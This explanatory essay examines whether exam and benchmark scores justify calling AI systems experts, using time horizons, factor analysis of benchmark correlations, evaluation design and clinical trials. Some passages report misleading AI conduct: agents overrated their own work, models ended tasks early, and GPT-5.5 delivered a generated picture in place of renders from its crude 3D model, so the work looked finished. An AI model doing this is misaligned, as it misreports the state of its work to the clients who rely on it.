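An agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a chance of 0.5^(40/12), or about 10%, on a 40-hour task. Its 80% horizon is the value of *t* that solves 0.5^(*t*/12) = 0.8, which is 12 × 0.322, or about 3.9 hours. An employer who wants four successes in five could therefore give it only tasks that take up to about half a workday.

Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has about a 5.6% chance of making a fatal mistake each hour. To complete 80% of 40-hour tasks, it would have to reduce this to about 0.56%, a tenfold improvement. Ord suggests that a long task may consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, as in the 50-step example.

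Claude Mythos Preview does not fit this model well. A 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, but METR measured only 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's kind of curve can pass through both measured points, and it gives quite different predictions for long tasks:

| Length of task | Chance of success with constant failure rate | Chance of success on a curve through both measured points |
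|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 32% |

So Mythos Preview is less dependable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, and it may be more dependable on long ones. The last row is only an illustration, because there are no reliable measurements for tasks that long. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the mismatch with Ord's model is even larger.

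One possible reason is that an agent's failure rate depends on the kind of task. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 64 hours on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would be about 12 hours. With a single constant failure rate, that horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 10% chance of success on a 40-hour task. This agent's figures would be 2.7 hours and 32%, and almost all of its successes on 40-hour tasks would come from the half it is good at. An employer would need to know which half a task belongs to, and the task's length would be a poor guide.

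The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken people and found that agents' success did not fall as the time increased, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons therefore don't work for this benchmark. METR's tasks are more alike, so length probably explains more of the difference in agents' success on them.

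### Research and software

Research is a hard test because the outcome is unknown when the work starts. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the unpublished research questions of two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly. Engineering was clearly not what held these agents back. However, two papers are far too few to show how often agents succeed at research, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach because they had already answered the questions themselves.

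OpenAI reports more success with narrower research tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

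Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it makes the success rate hard to compare with METR's, since METR's agents work alone. An agent that gets stuck after three hours fails a METR task, while at OpenAI a researcher can redirect it and the task may still count as a success. If "well-defined" means that a person has already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer, the agent can also skip the part of research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents may have found hardest.

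Under human supervision, agents have also ported Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days of actual running time. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. This is impressive because a port that large takes a huge number of steps, and one serious mistake can break the whole program. An agent with a constant failure rate and no way to recover from mistakes would have almost no chance of finishing.

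But a port is unusually easy to check. The original program defines what the new one should do, so agents can run both and compare the results. Tests can catch mistakes soon after they happen, as a proof checker does in mathematics, and the supervisors could catch others. The port is good evidence that agents can sustain work for many days when they get frequent, trustworthy feedback. It is weaker evidence that they can plan a shop's expansion, where the first reliable feedback may be the next year's accounts.

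### What long work requires

In a long project, the reason for a decision on Monday may matter on Thursday, whereas an exam candidate can answer question 40 without remembering question 3. Remembering earlier work is particularly hard for models because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. When it fills up, software typically replaces the earlier work with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. An agent that has lost this detail may try the same fix again. With OpenAI's newer method, Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and searches the earlier text.

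Taking notes seems to matter a lot in long tasks. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a start-up through a simulated year, over hundreds of turns. They managed employees, chose contracts and had to pay growing wages. The only way to keep information after it had dropped out of the context window was to write it on a scratchpad, and use of the scratchpad predicted success better than anything else. This is a correlation, and better models may simply take more notes, but notes would plausibly help. Failing to spot clients who tried to cheat the company accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and an agent that didn't write down that a client had cheated could accept another contract from the same client.

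Planning also becomes more important as the work gets longer. Some models in the simulation took on too many projects at once. An exam candidate can make a similar mistake by spending an hour on one question, but the examiner has already divided the work into questions and stated the marks for each. The start-up's manager has to decide which work is worth doing, and a poor choice in spring can leave too little money for wages in autumn.

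A wrong number in a project can spoil everything that follows, whereas a wrong exam answer usually loses only the marks for one question. When Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer on whether to open a new store, it relied on forecasts that added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. Its later calculations used the inflated earnings, and it recommended a loan that would have broken the retailer's agreement with its lenders. A project does give an agent time to go back and fix a mistake, which an exam question often doesn't, but this helps only if the agent finds the mistake. In the retailer's case, nothing in the later calculations would have looked wrong.

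Finally, an exam ends when the candidate answers the last question or runs out of time, but an agent usually decides for itself when its work is finished, and it can stop too early. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns on a set of office tasks and did worse than models that took more, which is consistent with ending tasks prematurely. In the GDPval study, GPT-5 was evidently able to inspect its finished files but originally did so in only 15% of cases. A prompt that told it to check its work raised this to 97% and improved its win rate by five percentage points.

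The Center for AI Safety also found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent to review each draft as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising until the reviewer accepts the draft or the budget runs out. This improved the results, but AI reviewers can also overrate work. The Center built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human evaluators on earlier models. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted 6.3%.

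One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. A client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator rather than from that model. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done. To discover the problem, a reviewer had to open the 3D file in the right program and look around the room.

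## Do the traits of expertise vary together across models?

Checking a 3D model or a long proof takes time and often special software, so it would be convenient if exam scores showed which AI models to trust. They could do this if models with higher scores also tended to be more reliable, better calibrated, and better at finding errors and finishing long projects. Researchers can find out by giving a group of models the same tests and seeing which scores correlate.

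### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. For every pair of tests, they calculate the correlation across models. If all the correlations are positive, the tests show a positive manifold, meaning that models that do well on one test tend to do well on every other. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained it.

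Factor analysis describes such a pattern with fewer numbers than there are tests. In the simplest version, each score (on a standard scale) has two parts:

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose exams in chemistry, law and history have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Chemistry and law then correlate at 0.72, chemistry and history at 0.63, and law and history at 0.56.

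A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. The loading for chemistry, for example, is

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

The factor explains 81% of the variance in chemistry scores, 64% in law and 49% in history, or about 65% on average. Each exam's share is its squared loading.

One factor may not be enough when there are more tests. For example, if physics and chemistry scores correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings, the researcher needs a second factor for the sciences. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the factors that explain more variance than those in the random tables.

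### What a general factor shows about causes

A general factor summarises correlations without explaining them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the correlations from the claim that a single capacity causes them, and lists several theories that accept the correlations but reject a single cause.

The oldest of these theories, from 1916, is that tests draw on overlapping samples of many small skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Factor analysis will yield a strong general factor, even though the example contains no general ability. Another theory, mutualism, is that skills help one another develop, as reading helps someone learn history.

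Traits could vary together across models for other reasons. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that later models tend to be better at everything. The cause matters when we guess about a trait that nobody has tested. If high scores come from a shared ability to reason, that ability would probably help a model find errors too, but if they come from separate training for each kind of test, a trait that no popular benchmark measures might not improve at all.

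### One factor or several?

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between test scores. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they expected the tests to group by abilities that psychologists have identified in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not get a statistical model with those groups to fit acceptably. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor might reflect achievement, meaning what the models had learned, more than intelligence.

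Ryan Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But the factors were correlated, and the fit was below the usual standard, as one might expect with so few models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

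The number of factors depends partly on how researchers treat the scores. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he used a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, he instead found three factors, which explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The positive correlations are therefore better established than any particular number of factors.

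### Size and release date

Children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Model size and release date can create similar correlations between models' abilities. If developers improve both coding and legal knowledge every year, the two will correlate across models released in different years, even if being good at one doesn't help with the other.

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models with the same release date. If the scores have a correlation of *r* with each other, and each has a correlation of *d* with release date, the partial correlation is

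(*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

Suppose *r* is 0.79 and *d* is 0.71. The partial correlation is then (0.79 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.58, and the share of variance that one score explains in the other falls from 62% to 33%. These illustrative numbers are based on *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), where 0.79 is the average correlation between benchmarks, but 0.71 is roughly the correlation of release date with a general factor, not with each benchmark.

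Most of the correlation remains when real data are adjusted for model size or release date. Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, and the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer removed the trend over time from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, and the mean fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Removing the trend over time also removes real improvements in newer models, which may have a common cause. Neither adjustment fully accounts for training, because two models of the same size and date can still differ a lot in how much they had.

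*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared only models of similar size, using 52 models that each had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Six benchmarks based on exams formed one cluster, and five of them had correlations above 0.7 with one another. But one test of common sense correlated at only 0.20 and 0.06 with two other tests of common sense, and three tests of summarising fell into three different clusters. These models were small even for 2025, so the results may not apply to today's leading models. Some of the weak correlations may also reflect noise in the tests, since a noisy test correlates weakly with everything. The results still show that scores on exams can correlate strongly while scores on other tests of supposedly similar abilities do not.

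Krakauer also compared models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the general factor fell over time:

| Period | Models | Share explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. Restriction of range could also explain some of it. When all the leading models score close to 100% on a benchmark, small chance differences determine their order, and correlations with other benchmarks weaken. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the general factor still explained 93% of the variance. A general factor can therefore separate one generation of models from the next very well but be much less useful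 for choosing between two models released in the same month.

After removing the general factor from five benchmarks, he finds that the remaining correlations average −0.24, which he takes as further evidence of specialisation. But this average comes mostly from the method. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, removing the general factor leaves each model with residual scores that add up to about zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks at 0.53.

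### Exams and professional work

Zhu tested whether benchmarks of professional work measure something that other benchmarks don't. The data, taken from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four benchmarks were "economic": a version of GDPval, a test of command-line tasks, and two tests of tool-using agents, one of them in banking. The other eight included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

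Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Parallel analysis, which compares the variance each factor explains with a threshold from random tables, kept only one factor. That factor explained 79% of the variance, equivalent to 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, compared with a threshold of 1.8. A second factor explained the equivalent of 0.9 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.6.

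After Zhu removed the effect of release date, parallel analysis still kept only one factor. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu chose before the analysis. But 96 configurations is a small sample for this kind of test, which could miss a small second factor.

Zhu also tested how well the other 11 benchmarks predict each economic benchmark, summarising them either as a single average or as three factors. On configurations not used to fit the predictions, the average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best (squared error fell by 0.037, 95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). With two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the single average did better.

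Using three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The scores therefore contain some information that a single number misses, but it is not specific to professional work.

The 77% is good evidence that models that score high in general also tend to do well on work-like tasks. But it overstates how well exams alone would predict performance on those tasks, because the 11 benchmarks always included the other three economic ones. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a better test. Even with the three factors, some predictions for GDPval were far off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than its other scores suggested, while a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning did better by more than one standard deviation.

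### Accuracy and the other expert traits

Most of these analyses correlate one kind of accuracy with another. If scores on chemistry, law and programming go together, a model that is good at chemistry is probably good at law. But we still can't tell whether it can detect its own errors or would give the same answer if asked the same question again.

AA-Omniscience is the exception in Zhu's data, because it deducts points for wrong answers. It correlates positively with all the other benchmarks and belongs to the same cluster as nine of them. When Zhu removed the effect of release date and extracted three factors anyway, AA-Omniscience had a loading of 0.69 on the factor most closely tied to the economic benchmarks, but only 0.12 on the factor most closely tied to GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond's own loading on that factor was 0.95.

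These loadings are tentative evidence that avoiding wrong answers goes with practical work more than with exam success. Zhu treats the pattern as exploratory because parallel analysis did not support using three factors. AA-Omniscience also rewards right answers, so its scores could correlate with accuracy even if knowing when to abstain did not. Discrimination would be a better measure here because it is separate from accuracy.

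A full test would measure exam accuracy and the six expert traits in the same models. Seven measures form 21 pairs, so the result would be a matrix of 21 correlations. Separate studies supply evidence for some of the pairs that include accuracy, each with a different group of models:

| Trait | Study | How the trait relates to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Rabanser and colleagues (15 agents) | The six most reliable agents were also the six most accurate. |
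| Calibrated uncertainty | Rabanser and colleagues (15 agents) | The most accurate agent on GAIA was the worst at separating its successes from its failures. |
| Error detection | *Self-Correction Bench* (14 models) | Larger and smaller models had similar blind spots for their own errors. |
| Recognising badly posed questions | Petrov and colleagues (10 models) | Models that solved more problems accepted fewer false statements (correlation −0.62). |
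| Sustained work | Zhu (96 configurations) | Economic and academic benchmarks had strong positive correlations. |

The result for reliability is unlikely to be a coincidence. If reliability and accuracy were unrelated, the chance that the same six of 15 agents led both rankings would be 1 in 5,005. But the agents' release dates span more than two years, so general progress could have raised both. Part of the connection is also mathematical, since very high accuracy guarantees consistency.

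The correlation for false statements is also uncertain. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to just above zero, so the relationship could be anywhere from very strong to absent. The result for error detection compares models by size, which is only a rough guide to accuracy.

The missing pairs matter too, because if reliability, calibration and error detection went together, a test of one would be a good guide to the others, even if exams were not. But Şenol and colleagues found only a weak and uncertain correlation between two closely related abilities: declining unanswerable questions and being well calibrated on the rest.

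### How models differ from people as a sample

A thousand models provide far less independent evidence about how traits go together than a thousand doctors from different families and schools, because many models are built from the same base models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 leaderboard models, but many were merged, compressed or further trained versions of the same few base models.

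Suppose a researcher has 100 models in ten families of ten, and half the variation in scores is between families. For estimating an average, these models provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A researcher who treats all 100 as independent will be too confident in the result.

Developers also choose which models to release, and Kearns notes that they might release only those that do well in internal tests. If a developer releases only models that are strong at mathematics, writing or both, the correlation between the two skills will be lower among its released models than among all the models it trained.

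The biggest difference between models and human experts is that developers can train a model for a particular trait. A developer can add a penalty for wrong answers to a model's training and give the new version to millions of users at once, while a medical school would find it hard to make all its graduates better calibrated without changing anything else about them.

Hardy and colleagues found signs that such choices affect some abilities and not others. After accounting for the general factor, models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on an instruction-following test and lower on a test of informal reasoning, although the second estimate was less stable. Similarly, GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 was far larger on MathArena's false statements than on ordinary research questions.

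A single release can therefore change how two traits relate, so a correlation among last year's models may not hold for the next one. A correlation found among doctors ten years ago probably still holds roughly today, because medical training changes slowly.

### Can a general score stand in for the missing tests?

Nobody can test a new model for everything, so a buyer has to generalise from some of its results. A strong general factor makes this reasonable. Krakauer cites evidence that *g* predicts people's job performance and educational attainment, and the general factor explains more of the variance in models' scores than in people's. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor was stable when they changed the sample of questions, so it does not depend on a few unusual ones.

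The best support comes from tests that look nothing like exams. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. Models had to complete patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.50. Standard benchmark scores thus helped predict performance on quite different tasks, as someone who trusts exam scores would expect.

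However, scores on the pattern test with images had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three attempts at an easy image version of the box search, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A buyer could not have learned about this inconsistency from the model's average on standard benchmarks.

If exam scores have a correlation of *r* with another trait, knowing a model's exam score reduces the standard deviation of our uncertainty about that trait by a factor of √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.79 leaves 61% of the original standard deviation, and 0.58, the illustrative figure for models with the same release date, leaves 81%. Differences among the very top models are especially hard to interpret. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by their leaderboard scores, only one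 model from the original top 1% remained there.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that any model has a trait to the same degree as an expert. Suppose the share of flawed questions that models notice rises exactly in line with their exam scores, from 10% for the weakest model to 40% for one that matches experts on the exam. If the experts notice 80%, that model notices only half as many as they do. Comparing models with experts therefore requires giving the flawed questions to experts too.

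## What evidence would justify calling a system an expert?

Professions require more than a written exam before they let people practise. They also watch candidates at work, supervise them for a while and check samples of their later work. AI systems could go through similar steps.

### Practical exams, supervised practice and audit

British medical students must pass both the written and practical parts of the Medical Licensing Assessment before they can join the medical register, according to the General Medical Council's *Taking the MLA*. A high score on the written part does not make up for failing the practical. The written part has two papers of 100 questions each (Medical Schools Council, *The AKT FAQs for UK medical students*, 2023) and resembles the multiple-choice exams on which models have matched doctors. In the practical part, examiners typically watch candidates do a series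 of short tasks, such as examining a patient or explaining a diagnosis.

Doctors who trained abroad usually take a different written exam and practical. According to the GMC's *A guide to the PLAB test*, the standard is the knowledge and skills of a doctor starting the second year of postgraduate training. A British graduate reaches that point only after a year of supervised work.

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (not MathArena's paper of the same title), Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) ask how a medical practice should assess "Dr. A.I.", a job applicant with excellent exam results. They propose listing the qualities that safe practice requires and choosing a suitable assessment for each. To assess empathy, for instance, examiners could have a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 passed Japanese medical licensing exams,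 but language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. The total score did not reveal this. The proposal is sensible, but Sun, Gibbons and colleagues have not shown that it predicts how systems do on new tasks.

Some systems have already worked under supervision. AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, talked to real patients at a clinic while human supervisors watched. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the supervisors described its clinical performance as strong and said they could mostly just observe. They also warned that patients and doctors might rely on it too much. Only five of the seven supervisors gave interviews, and their impressions don't measure how often AMIE made errors.

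An audit does count errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but 7.8% contained a recommendation that the physicians considered actively harmful. In at least 101 of the 115 harmful cases, the guidance must therefore have agreed with the guidelines, so a test that scored only agreement would have missed the harm.

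### Two traits and two methods

Using both written and practical tests also helps show whether two traits are related. Scores on two written tests may correlate because the traits are related, or only because some models are good at written tests.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In one example, from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have been rating how much they liked each classmate, in which case the 0.74 correlation doesn't show that polite children are honest. The word-association test was also poor, since its scores were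 barely repeatable.

Suppose researchers measure error detection and the ability to recognise badly posed questions in a group of models. Each model takes a written test of both traits. It also does a simulated job, in which the files contain planted errors and a client makes some requests that rest on a mistake. The correlations across models might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Errors, written test | Bad questions, written test | Errors, simulated job | Bad questions, simulated job |
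|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, written test | (0.90) | | | |
| Bad questions, written test | 0.50 | (0.90) | | |
| Errors, simulated job | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Bad questions, simulated job | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are test reliabilities, which show how repeatable each set of scores is. The others fall into three groups:

- **Same trait, different methods (0.50).** Models that catch errors on paper also tend to catch them on the job, so the two tests of error detection seem to measure the same thing. The same goes for bad questions.
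- **Different traits, same method (0.50).** This could mean that the traits go together, or only that the tests share a format.
- **Different traits, different methods (0.10).** These tests share neither a trait nor a format, so a high correlation here would be good evidence that the traits go together.

The table is therefore evidence against a bundle of traits. It would be evidence for one if both 0.10s were 0.40. When the methods have nothing else in common, dividing the 0.10 or 0.40 by the same-trait correlation of 0.50 roughly estimates how strongly the underlying traits correlate. The estimate is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2 for the table and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 for the alternative. Written tests alone would have shown a correlation of 0.50 in both cases.

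If tests of two different traits correlate as highly as two tests of the same trait, it is hard to justify treating the traits as separate. Campbell and Fiske give "social intelligence" as an example. Three tests of it correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, and at 0.29 to 0.48 with tests of general mental alertness.

Researchers would need about 40 independent models with similar release dates for a 95% interval around 0.40 to exclude 0.10.

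### A system that gives tax advice

A buyer usually wants to know how one particular system compares with qualified people. Suppose a company sells a system as an expert tax adviser. Before anyone can test this claim, the company has to say which clients and tasks it covers and how much help the system gets. For example, it might claim that the system prepares annual tax returns and answers questions about them as well as a qualified adviser would, for self-employed people in one country who have no foreign income, with nobody checking its work.

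A pass in the profession's written exam would be some evidence for this, but the company would still have to support the step that Kane calls extrapolation, from the exam to real clients. It could test each trait separately:

| Trait | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Give the system the same clients' papers five times, reordered and with the questions reworded, and compare the tax due. |
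| Calibrated uncertainty | Ask how likely each doubtful deduction is to survive an inspection, then compare the answers with the decisions of former inspectors. |
| Tacit know-how | Have actors play clients who bring a box of receipts and volunteer little, and see whether the system asks what an experienced adviser would. |
| Error detection | Mix correct returns with returns that contain planted errors, and count both missed errors and false alarms. |
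| Recognising badly posed questions | Have a client ask how to deduct the cost of a family holiday, or ask about the wrong tax year. |
| Sustained work | Have the system look after a client through a simulated year in which the business changes and the tax office sends a query. |

Qualified advisers should do the same tasks as the system, with the same papers, reference works and deadlines, and the graders should not know who produced which answer. The advisers should also regularly do this kind of work. Otherwise the comparison could be too easy for the system, as when chemists answer physics questions on GPQA Diamond.

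How many cases would the company need? Suppose the system and the advisers both handle a share *p* of cases correctly, and the buyer would accept a system that is worse by at most *d*. To have an 80% chance of showing this with a 95% confidence interval, each side needs about

7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent cases. If *p* is 90% and *d* is 5 percentage points, that is about 565 cases each. A margin of 2.5 points would require four times as many. Giving both sides the same cases can reduce the number, but results from only a few advisers would say little about the profession. The company should also choose the margin before it sees the results.

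### No serious errors in 300 cases

Getting 90% of cases right doesn't rule out an occasional disaster, such as advice that leads a client to commit tax fraud. Suppose reviewers look for such errors in 300 cases and find none. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

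(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. With 300 cases, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember the rule when someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only rates above about 6%.

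If reviewers found no serious errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be 1%. At that rate, a system with 20,000 clients would make 200 serious errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If the reviewers found one serious error in the 300 cases, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that cases are independent and equally likely to produce an error, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Three hundred plumbers with nearly identical returns provide much less evidence than 300 varied clients, and running one client's return 300 times shows nothing about other clients. A new version of the model may have a different error rate, so the company can't simply add the new version's cases to the old ones. The reviewers also have to be able to recognise serious errors.

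### Trials in clinics

Medicine has some of the best evidence from real work. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in clinical trials of AI. Deaths matter more than changes in a doctor's notes, but a change in deaths is harder to attribute to a model because deaths depend on many other things.

A study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, shows why both clinicians' errors and patients' outcomes are worth measuring. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Penda and OpenAI, covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians who used a model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who read the records, but patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

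Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in 16 of the clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death.

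Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, though it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely. However, in the notes from a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the model, and treatment plans were also better.

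Better notes may have made little difference because most patients recover anyway and clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 cases in which the model raised its most serious alert, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. The trial was also too small to measure rare harms reliably. Only 31 patients in the analysis died or went to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

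Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked patients about their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used it without help from staff and 4.4 minutes for patients who didn't use it. However, the patients talked to the chatbot for about three and a half minutes, which is longer than the consultation time saved. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports much more useful than the usual ones, but the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial's main outcomes did not include patients' health.

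Older AI tools have a similar record. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies of tools that clinicians had used with real patients. None of the tools was based on a large language model. Some helped find disease, but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit.

In both randomised trials of language models, a clinician still saw every patient and made the decisions. The trials are therefore evidence about models as assistants. Showing that a model can replace a qualified clinician would require a trial in which the model works without one.

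### Is this a double standard?

It can seem unfair to hold an AI system to these standards, because nobody reviews 3,000 of a human tax adviser's cases before letting her work, and few advisers would do well on all six traits.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they point out that no person is perfect or can do every cognitive task, so neither should be required of machines. They describe several levels of evidence and think leading models have reached the expert level, which includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and should do the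 same for AI.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on benchmarks is not the same as flexible, reliable competence, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They describe a study in which people and models judged how trustworthy news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models still tended to give confident verdicts.

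Chen and colleagues are right that machines and people should face the same standard. If qualified advisers notice 80% of flawed requests, it would be unfair to fail a system that does the same for missing the rest. But the same standard can require more evidence in one case than in another. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a plant, but not if we know that many people make convincing imitations. Similarly, we know how a medical graduate trained, which makes her exam score more informative than a model's.

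Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that matching answers can hide important differences. But they also claim that similar behaviour gives no insight into whether a system has abilities such as judgment and error correction, and their own example suggests that it can. People and models behaved differently once someone looked at their confidence as well as their verdicts. Wider tests of behaviour can therefore show whether a system does what an expert does, even if we don't know how it does it. Whether it has general intelligence is a separate question, since a tax adviser only needs to be good at tax.

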